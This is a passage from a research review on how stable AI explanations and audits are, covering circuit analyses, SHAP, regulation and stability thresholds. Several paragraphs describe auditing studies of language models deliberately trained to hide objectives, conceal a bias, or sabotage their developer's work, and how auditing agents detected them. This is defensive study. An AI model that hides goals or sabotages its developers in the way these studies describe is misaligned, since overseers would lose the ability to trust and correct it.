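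Language models that audit other models also report many doubtful problems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, made 24 copies of them, and planted one flaw in each copy, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see only their predictions, and nobody told it about the planted flaws.

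GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. About 60% of those failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in a model's predictions, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models without a planted flaw.

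Repeating an audit means trading missed faults against false alarms. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of reporting a real fault and a 10% chance of reporting a particular false one. If the auditor makes five independent runs and accepts anything reported at least once, they catch the real fault 97% of the time but also accept the false one 41% of the time. If they require at least two reports, the figures fall to 81% and 8%. If they require at least three, the figures fall to 50% and 1%, so they are no more likely to catch the real fault than with a single run.

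### A different reason on another day

Hwang and colleagues twice explained one loan refusal by the same trained model. The first explanation listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main factors. The second listed savings, the checking account and credit history. An applicant might reapply for a smaller loan after reading the first, or spend a year building up their savings after reading the second.

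The lender can check either piece of advice by changing those entries in the application and running the model again. SHAP scores alone do not show whether a smaller loan would have been approved. An applicant who receives only one explanation also cannot know that another run would have given different reasons.

### Two auditors with different settings

Mahale analyzed GPT-2 small thousands of times, and the results show how often two analysts of the same model would contradict each other. The model's task was to complete sentences such as one in which Tom gives a drink to Anna.

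The planned grid had 18,480 combinations of seven settings, all from published software. One of the seven methods for scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement like one a developer might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because its randomness would have added to the variation.

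If n_c analyses support claim c, and there are N analyses in total, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if three of four analyses agree, F = 1 − (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 50%, because three of the six pairs disagree. For Mahale's 7,561 analyses, which produced nine different claims, F was 73.2%. If the nine claims had been equally common, F would have been about 89%.

The most common claim, at 41.1%, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Regardless of whether they called the circuit distributed or sparse, 47.9% of the analyses pointed to the early layers, 43.6% to the late layers and 8.5% to the middle. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision named only the part of the input that mattered, but it still flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

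### Settings mattered more than the seed

To see which choices caused the disagreement, Mahale compared only pairs of analyses that shared a particular setting:

| Setting that both analysts share | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Measure used to evaluate the circuit | 59.4% | 0.1377 |
| What replaces the value of a removed edge | 70.1% | 0.0302 |
| Method for scoring edges | 70.2% | 0.0298 |
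| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 70.7% | 0.0246 |
| How the prompt is altered | 70.9% | 0.0224 |
| Version of the prompt | 72.3% | 0.0084 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.0009 |

Agreeing on the evaluation measure removed about 150 times as much disagreement as agreeing on a seed, which removed almost none. The analysts' choices therefore mattered far more than chance. Because the seed determined which prompts the program sampled, this also suggests that collecting more prompts would not have made the analysts agree. However, the flip rate for two analyses that differ only in their seed could still be substantial, and the table does not give it.

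Standardising any one setting would not have removed the contradictions, since 59.4% of pairs still disagreed even when they shared an evaluation measure. The choices that most affected a circuit's size also differed from those that most affected the claim. The combination of how the prompt was altered and what replaced a removed edge accounted for 78.8% of the variation in size, while the evaluation measure accounted for only 0.7%. A regulator who standardised the choices with the largest effect on size would therefore have left most of the contradictory claims in place.

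### How much of the disagreement was about size

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and much of the contradiction was between very small and very large ones. Mahale's counts imply that circuits of 5,000 or more edges account for 87% of the analyses behind the most common claim. A 10-edge circuit in the late layers could lie entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit that is mostly in the early layers. Two analysts describing these circuits would make contradictory statements even though the circuits were compatible.

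When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That average includes the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same claim. Among smaller circuits, the published counts imply that about 45% of same-size pairs led to different claims about the layers. A developer could avoid that disagreement by always reporting a very large circuit, but a circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the network and explains little.

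Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. With size held fixed, claims that included the size class flipped in 27.5% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. When size was not held fixed, the random circuits looked misleadingly stable (67.7% of pairs flipped, against 73.2% for the discovered circuits), because a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the network and so always leads to the same claim.

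### What the flip rate leaves out

More than half of the 15,840 analyses (52.3%) found no circuit that passed their own threshold, so the most common claim had the support of only 20% of all the analyses that ran. The failure rate also varied by evaluation measure. Almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much the output changes when the analyst removes it, produced a claim. But 77.9% of the analyses that used sufficiency, which scores how well the circuit works alone, produced none. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the claims, though only a quarter of the planned analyses used it. The flip rate might have been different if each measure had produced the same number of claims.

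The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight. Auditors tend to copy each other's settings, so two of them would probably agree more often than if each had picked settings at random from the grid. They could still agree on a wrong claim about the circuit.

The main limitation is that Mahale tested one small model on one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it. Larger models have more layers and components, and Mahale does not predict whether their flip rates would be higher or lower. Mahale also proposes a pass rule based on the modal share, and none of the claims in this experiment would meet it.

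### Choosing the favourable analysis

A developer who wanted to report that the behaviour lies in the late layers would need only a few attempts. Since 43.6% of Mahale's claims placed it there, five analyses picked at random from those that gave a claim would include at least one such claim 94% of the time. Only 8.5% of the claims placed it in the middle layers, but 26 analyses would include at least one of those 90% of the time. Each analysis would use only published settings, so a reader who saw just one would have no obvious reason to object.

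Even at an honest developer, an analyst who expects an explanation to highlight the late layers may keep adjusting the settings until it does, then stop. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the pitfalls that audits should check for, and recommend testing on random or complete data and reporting negative cases. Their advice concerns hand-picked tasks and examples, but hand-picked settings are just as much of a problem. Mahale guarded against this by publishing a timestamped plan before the main experiment and drafting two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

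### The price of repetition

The work needed to repeat an analysis varies widely. The five SHAP runs that Hwang and colleagues compared on the large credit dataset took about a day each. Mahale had to run the circuit search 1,320 times, even though each search could be used for 12 combinations of evaluation measure and threshold. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra in the stroke study took 16 minutes, so an auditor could repeat it three times within an hour.

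Human audits are harder to repeat, because a team that has learned what was wrong with a model already knows the answer when it investigates again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using an AI agent as the auditor. The agent ran 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 runs in total.

### When conclusions are steadier than explanations

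An unstable explanation does less damage if the auditor uses it as a lead and checks it against the model's behaviour. One of the AuditBench models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation but not to admit it. SAE features related to AI governance led the auditing agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. If a different SAE had lacked those features, the agent might have missed the bias, but the missing features would not have led it to make a false claim. The danger is greater when the explanation is itself the evidence, as it is for a claim about which layers perform a task.

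Blind audits show whether different auditors reach the same conclusion. In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it, which is encouraging because they didn't know what to look for. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The one failure also means that half of the possible pairs of teams disagree, a flip rate of 50%.

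AI agents later attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Two independent agents with a 13% success rate would agree 77% of the time, but almost always because both had failed. Anthropic had developed the agents on this task, so their success rate on a new one could be lower.

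In the regulation example, the agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. The SAE clearly helped, but it also raised the flip rate between runs from 12.5% to 53%, because the agent had previously failed almost every time. Every run used the same SAE, so the remaining variation came from the agent. With an activation oracle, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. Even these counts are generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

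SAEs gave little benefit across AuditBench as a whole, and some tools made the agent's results worse. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model's answers then often included false confessions. The agent followed up on these confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts and did not examine the audited model's internals.

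Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a more successful blind audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The study used one human auditor, so it does not show whether two would agree. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and the evidence came from their behaviour, not from explanations of their internal workings.

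The steadiest conclusions came from the stroke models. Liu and Yang found that, over three runs on each flawed model, GPT-6 Astra detected 23 of the 24 planted flaws every time and missed the other every time. The missed flaw, a reversed effect of a visual and spatial disorder on the risk of death, was the smallest of the planted reversals. More runs would probably not have caught it, but a short program written to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24. The three runs used the same language model and may have shared its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

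In all these audits, researchers had planted the fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how they planted it, and that a tool's success may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. AuditBench supports the first point. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

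An audit's conclusion may also stay the same from run to run because it depends little on the explanation. In a 2026 test, Anthropic asked AI predictors to judge whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors could examine the model's activations with an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. If auditors rely mainly on transcripts, their agreement is not evidence that their explanations are stable.

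## What laws and supervisors require of explanations

The EU's AI Act and US credit law both require explanations of some kind, but neither sets a minimum level of stability for them. These laws combine duties that are easy to confuse. A lender may have to explain a refusal to the applicant, and the developer of its model may have to document how the model works. Either may also have to show that an explanation is reliable, for example that a second analysis would give the same reasons. Legislation already includes duties to explain and to document, but a duty to show reliability appears only in partial form, mostly in guidance and research proposals.

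### The EU AI Act

The Act places most of these duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Deployers, such as banks that use the system, must give explanations to the people affected. The main provisions cover only high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and many medical devices.

| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Applies from |
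|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2 | Providers document the system's logic and design for authorities and assessment bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Providers give deployers the information they need to interpret outputs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | August 2026 |

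The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

In the copy of Annex IV published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, point 2(b) requires providers to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. Mahale, who turned circuits into statements of this kind, considers research on models' internal workings the obvious source of such evidence. But point 2(b) comes under the heading of design specifications, and a provider could plausibly satisfy it by describing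 the type of model, its training objective and its inputs. These stay the same however often someone reruns a circuit search, so unstable circuits are a problem for this document only if the provider chooses to include them.

Point 2(e) comes closer to covering explanations of individual outputs. It requires an assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. A provider that relies on heat maps for this purpose would have to assess them, but the text does not mention reruns, paraphrases or retraining. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form.

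The AI Act's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet this duty. But the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not require every provider to build an explanation tool.

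Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The word "correctly" is the closest the Act comes to requiring reliable explanations, because an overseer misled by an explanation cannot interpret the output correctly. Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness apply to the system's performance, so a credit model that gives the same applicant the same score every time could meet them even if its SHAP explanation changed with every run.

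### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes using output from most kinds of AI system listed in Annex III. A person has a right to an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

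An unstable ranking of features could change what a bank gives as the main elements of a decision. But the right to an explanation concerns the whole decision, which may also involve a loan officer and the bank's own lending rules, so a bank might answer without using feature attributions. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, that people can act on them and that they lead to redress. An explanation that changes from day to day would be hard to act on, so such guidelines could indirectly cover stability.

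The right may have little effect before December 2027. The 2026 amendment did not change its starting date, but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A borrower who is refused a loan could argue that the right already applies, and the bank could reply that it covers only high-risk systems and that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The European Union exempts AI systems from its high-risk rules if they are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial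 assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Routine retraining would often not qualify, although it can change which features a model relies on. A provider could therefore retrain an exempt credit model every month, changing the reasons for its refusals, without bringing it under the new rules.

The Act contains no stability test, but the technical standards, which are now late, could still introduce one. Providers that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so they would have a reason to run any stability test in the standard.

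### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used SHAP. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

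The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

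This comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring that two analyses agree, but it sets no numerical threshold, and the two approved methods can rank the same applicant's reasons differently. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for income and 15 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 20 and 21, the applicant is 8 points short on income and 6 on credit history, so income ranks first. If the same applicant is instead compared with those who only just passed, and their averages are 16 and 22, the shortfalls are 4 and 7, so credit history ranks first. Choosing the comparison group is much like choosing the background data for SHAP, and the commentary leaves that choice to the lender.

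An unstable ranking does not always change the notice. If a lender gives four reasons, a swap between the top two features leaves the same four on the notice, but a swap between the fourth and fifth replaces one reason. In the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason changed for 43.2% of refused applicants, but this does not measure how many notices would have changed. Some of them would have received the same list in a different order, while other applicants could have kept their main reason but lost another. A lender could also combine salary and bonus into "insufficient income", which would remain true whichever of the two ranked higher. But the reasons have to be specific, which limits how far a lender can combine features.

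In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of those methods. That amounts to a duty to show reliability, but it covers whether explanations are faithful to the model, not whether they stay the same from run to run. The circular is guidance that the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons is in the regulation itself.

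### Banks' own models

Bank supervisors usually treat explanations as part of model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. In its 2023 principles on model risk, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority said banks may consider explainability when judging how complex an AI model is, but it set no figure for how stable an explanation should be.

Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, were much more critical of attribution methods in *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026). They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

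In one study, researchers fitted four types of model to each dataset, including linear regression and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They repeated this 500 times. The rankings almost always matched the true order when the features were independent, but when features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

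The experiment does not show how much of this error came from the explanation methods. Cickovic and Serafino compared each ranking with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted model computed. If a model had moved weight from one correlated feature to another, a perfectly faithful explanation of that model would still have scored badly. The distinction is essential for an auditor who has to explain why this model refused an applicant, though it hardly matters for one who wants to know what drives defaults in the real world.

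Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of related features and testing how structured changes to the inputs affect the output. These recommendations are their personal views, not Bank policy, so no bank has to follow them.

### Medical devices

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed making stability the first test that an explanation has to pass. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out four criteria for devices that explain their output:

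1. Consistency: similar inputs should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should agree with what experts or other reference data identify as relevant.
3. Fidelity: it should reflect how the model works (the property called faithfulness elsewhere).
4. Usefulness: it should help a clinician do the task.

An explanation has to pass the first three before clinicians test whether it is useful. The proposal is a research paper and does not bind manufacturers or the FDA.

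Lago and colleagues tested two heat-map methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. When they changed the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the similarity between heat maps varied noticeably, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions' positions much better than Eigen CAM.

Testing consistency before fidelity saves effort, but it can reject a faithful explanation. Suppose a detector relies on the lesion at a high radiation dose and on the surrounding tissue at a low one. A faithful heat map would change with the dose and might fail the consistency test, so nobody would measure its fidelity. A map that always highlighted the same bright tissue would pass. The clinician would then miss the warning that the detector itself is inconsistent. Measuring consistency and fidelity together would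 avoid this.

Lago and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They leave these to be defined and justified for each application, because consistency may matter more for some uses and fidelity for others.

### Should the law name the method?

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that regulators should require a fixed attribution method before they certify a medical device. The manufacturer would specify the method in its application, regulators would check that hospitals use the same one, and any change of method would need new validation.

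Their evidence comes from three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages. With a method called LayerCAM, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.777 for InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scored higher, at 0.690 compared with 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap with both methods. A manufacturer could therefore make InceptionV3 look like the most stable choice by reporting only the LayerCAM results.

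Naming the method in advance would prevent that kind of selection after the fact, but whoever chose the method would also be deciding which network looks best. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and there seems to be little reason for a regulator to require less. Naming the method alone would also leave its settings open. In Mahale's experiment, most pairs of analyses led to different claims even when they shared the most influential setting. If the law fixed every setting, the analyses would agree, but only because they repeated the same computation, like two runs with the same seed. A rule that named a method would also take years to revise if that method turned out to be unfaithful.

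In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose instead to require evidence that fits the claim an institution makes. The institution would write a "Validity Case" stating the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses it supports. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to gather more, narrow or withdraw the claim, or reconsider the decisions it had already made.

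On this view, disclosing feature attributions is not enough. An employer may show that a gap in someone's work history lowered their score, and that every rerun gives the same result, without having any evidence that the gap indicates a lack of integrity. When several explanations fit the data equally well, Mukundan and colleagues also suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. If half of the defensible analyses attribute a refusal to salary and half to bonus, a letter that gives low income as the reason is justified under all of them, but advice to negotiate a higher bonus is justified under only half.

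This approach relies heavily on the assessor. Two assessors could read the same Validity Case and disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, in which case the instability would come from the review instead of the explanation. An institution could also include only the analyses that support its claim, unless the rules required it to report the others.

Mahale proposes a compromise in which the company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each, and reports how many of the resulting analyses support its claim. The regulator would not have to decide which setting is correct, but it would have to check that the company had not left out settings that gave unfavorable results. An outside body would therefore probably need to maintain the list.

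## How stable an explanation must be

Researchers have proposed several minimum levels of stability, but no law sets one. Some of the proposed minimums apply to the parts of an explanation, such as the edges of a circuit, and others to the claim an auditor draws from it, so an explanation can meet one kind of minimum and not the other.

### What each proposed bar demands

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They describe the figure as tentative, and ask people who report a circuit below it to add a caveat. If two circuits have k edges each and share o of them, J = o/(2k − o), so the shared fraction is

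o/k = 2J / (1 + J) = 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89

To reach a Jaccard index of 0.8, two circuits of 200 edges would have to share 178 of them. By the same formula, the average of 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues measured under resampling corresponds to sharing about 72% of edges. In Mahale's experiment, where the settings varied too, only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

The mean index can also be high when some resamples give completely different circuits. If 90 of 100 resamples gave one circuit and the other ten gave a second circuit that shared no edges with it, the mean index would be 0.82, which passes. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of the index as well as its mean.

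Mahale sets the bar on the claim. A claim passes at a tolerance α if its modal share π* satisfies

π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale tried tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the most common claim, with 41.1% of the analyses, failed at all three.

Even with a modal share of 80%, two analyses picked at random disagree about a third of the time. Both support the most common claim 64% of the time (0.8²). They also agree on a minority claim 4% of the time (0.2²) if there is only one, and almost never if there are many.

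| Modal share | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% to 36% |
| 90% | 18% to 19% |
| 95% | 9.5% to 9.8% |

Mahale treated a flip rate above 20% as a sign of instability. A claim with a modal share of 80% would fail that test, even though it passes at the loosest tolerance. A claim needs a modal share of about 89% to keep its flip rate at or below 20%.

For numerical scores, the usual bar is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.75, which comes from clinical measurement. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests calling values from 0.75 to 0.90 "good", but it also states that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. Another common scale calls 0.75 "excellent", according to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*.

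The ICC is easier to interpret when converted to the probability that two randomly chosen features change order between two runs. If the scores are normally distributed and no run gives systematically higher scores than another, that probability is arccos(ICC)/π, which is 23% at an ICC of 0.75 and 33% at 0.50.

Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters, and they judge reliability by the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate alone. Detection scores on Pythia-160M had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.747 across two describing models, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.85, so their reliability could be moderate or good. The comparison also had one fewer describing model than the three raters Koo and Li recommend.

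Van der Ben and colleagues propose a more lenient check, which requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top-k lists of at least twice the chance level. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.02. Two lists that share a single feature score 0.05, which is enough to meet the overlap requirement. Meeting it can show that a ranking is not pure noise, but would not justify an auditor in relying on the ten features in one list.

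### Should the bar apply to the parts or to the claim?

Requiring a minimum overlap between the parts of repeated explanations can lead an audit to reject a sound claim. The repeated copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their largest model would fail because their average Jaccard index was less than half of the proposed minimum, although they worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. The tests for differences between common and rare words could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points or more, but they are still better evidence than edge overlap about whether the model copies both kinds of word by the same computation.

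Two circuits can also overlap enough to pass and still give opposite answers. Suppose two circuits of 200 edges each share 178, of which 89 are in the early layers and 89 in the late ones. The first circuit's other 22 edges are all early, and the second's are all late. Their Jaccard index is 178/222, or 0.802, so they pass. But the first circuit has 111 early edges and the second has 111 late ones, so a rule that reports where most of a circuit's edges lie gives "early" for the first and "late" for the second.

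Small numerical differences can have the same effect in a real audit. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fairness audits on fixed models and changed only how the hardware rounded numbers. In one analysis, a gap between groups moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, crossing the limit of 0.05 and changing the verdict from pass to fail, although the two gaps were practically the same. This was an exception, since rounding alone changed no verdict in the tests they had planned in advance.

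In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) found many more reversals in a similar kind of claim. They trained small dictionaries on artificial data whose true features they knew. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a high enough cosine similarity with it. Across three training seeds, 55% of the features counted as recovered in some runs but not in others, while the average similarity changed by at most 0.0054. An auditor who checked only the average would have concluded that the dictionaries were equally good and missed that they supported different claims about most of the features. However, individual features' scores could have changed even though the average barely did, so this result does not show that nearly identical dictionaries led to opposite claims.

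They also proved when such a claim must survive a change to the dictionary. If all directions have length 1, a cosine can't change by more than the distance the direction moves. Suppose a feature scores 0.93, the cutoff is 0.87, and the matching direction moves by at most 0.05. The new score is at least 0.88, so the feature still counts as recovered. If it had scored 0.89, the same movement could have reversed the claim.

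These guarantees held in every test but were useful only for small changes. They were not useful for any feature when comparing separately trained dictionaries, or even two stages of the same training run. An auditor who wants to know whether a claim will hold after retraining still has to retrain and check. However, the proof suggests that it is useful to report how far a score is from the cutoff along with the yes-or-no claim.

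The stability requirement should usually apply to the claim rather than to the parts of the explanation, because people act on the claim. Measuring the parts can still help explain why a claim changed. If the claim is about particular parts, such as that a certain edge is indispensable, those parts must be stable for the claim to be stable.

A stability requirement for claims needs a fixed rule for turning explanations into claims, and whoever writes the rule could bias the result. In Mahale's experiment, the flip rate was 73% with the original way of dividing circuits into size classes and between 70% and 77% with nine others, so that choice made little difference. Removing size from the claim had a larger effect, lowering the flip rate to 57%.

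### Deriving the threshold from the decision

Suppose an auditor believes that a claim is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong claim costs E, acting on a right one costs nothing, and withholding the claim costs W either way. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)E, so the auditor should act if (1 − p)E is less than W, which means

p > 1 − W/E

This is Chow's rule, which researchers have used since 1970 to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys its uses, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for more than two possible answers.

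Mahale's pass rule has the same form, with the tolerance α in place of W/E. A tolerance of 20% therefore makes sense if making a wrong claim does five times as much harm as withholding it, and a tolerance of 5% if it does 20 times as much. If withholding did no harm, a claim would have to be certain to pass, and no audit could provide that certainty.

However, the modal share is not the probability that a claim is right. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probabilities are only estimates, and a set of analyses can all share the same flaw. One rough correction is to let b be the chance that the method is misleading and its most common claim is wrong. If the method is not misleading, the auditor treats each analysis as equally likely to be the correct one. Then p = (1 − b)π*, and the auditor should act only if

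π* > (1 − W/E) / (1 − b)

If b is at least as large as W/E, the required share is 100% or more, so no amount of agreement is enough.

The costs in the following two examples are invented. In the first, a hospital is deciding whether to use a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The analyses suggest that the model relies on vital signs and not on the patient's ward. If the hospital accepts this claim and it is wrong, the harm will cost €5 million. Withholding the claim means two more months of testing, which would cost €100,000 in total. W/E is therefore 0.02, so the claim must be more than 98% likely to be right. If there is a 1% chance that the method is misleading, the required modal share is 0.98/0.99, or about 99%. If that chance is 2% or more, the hospital can't rely on the explanation, however many analyses agree. It should instead change the ward in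 the patient records and see whether the warnings change.

In the second example, a developer wants to know which layers to search first for the cause of a harmless bug. Following a wrong lead wastes a day's work, worth €600, and searching without a lead costs an extra €400. The lead is therefore worth following if the claim has only a one-third probability of being true. With a 10% chance that the method is misleading, the required modal share is 0.333/0.9, or 37%.

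Mahale's most common claim would pass in the second example, with 41.1% of the analyses that found a circuit, although it is far too weak for a regulatory filing. If the developer also counted the analyses that found no circuit, the claim's share would be only 20% and it would fail. An auditor should therefore fix the rule for handling failed analyses in advance, because it can decide the outcome. The number of possible claims also matters. If there were only two, the more common one would always pass a bar of 37%, because it would have at least half of the analyses.

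### Objections to any threshold

A stable explanation may still be wrong. The correction for b allows for this only if the auditor's estimate of b is realistic, and auditors seldom have much data to base one on. Mahale's large random circuits, for example, would pass with a modal share of 100% while revealing nothing about what the model had learned. An auditor can guard against this by running the same analyses on random circuits and rejecting the claim if those circuits support it just as consistently. Passing a stability threshold should be a minimum requirement, as van der Ben and colleagues say of their own check, and the claim still needs separate evidence that it is true.

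A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to make vaguer claims. Mahale wrote three versions of the statement for people affected by a decision, each with a different level of detail. The most common claim's share was 48% with eight possible claims, 49% with four and 73% with two. A developer could keep removing detail until only one claim was possible, and it would pass every time. The cost rule partly guards against this, because a claim too vague to guide a decision has no value to weigh against the risk of error. But someone has to decide before the analysis how specific the claim must be. For a refused applicant, the claim might have to name something they could change.

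Narrowing the permitted settings, for instance to those that produce very large circuits, has a similar effect. Mahale would let the company choose the list of settings, but Zhang and Chu want the auditor to declare the permitted ways of running the model before scoring it, then report the full range of results. Their approach seems safer, because the company has more to gain from a short list. The auditor should still have to justify each setting, since a few unreasonable ones could make any claim look unstable.

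Elangovan and Ting raise a different problem, that stability depends on the explanation method as well as the model. On X-rays showing COVID-19, the overlap between one network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. If the threshold were 0.7, the network would pass with LayerCAM and fail with Grad-CAM++.

Explanation methods need not all agree, because they measure different things. How many methods an auditor needs depends on how the claim is worded. "LayerCAM highlights the lower left lung" needs to be stable only under LayerCAM. "The model relies on the lower left lung" is a claim about the model, so the auditor should include other methods that could test it. If the methods disagree, the auditor can either make the narrower claim or find out which method is wrong.

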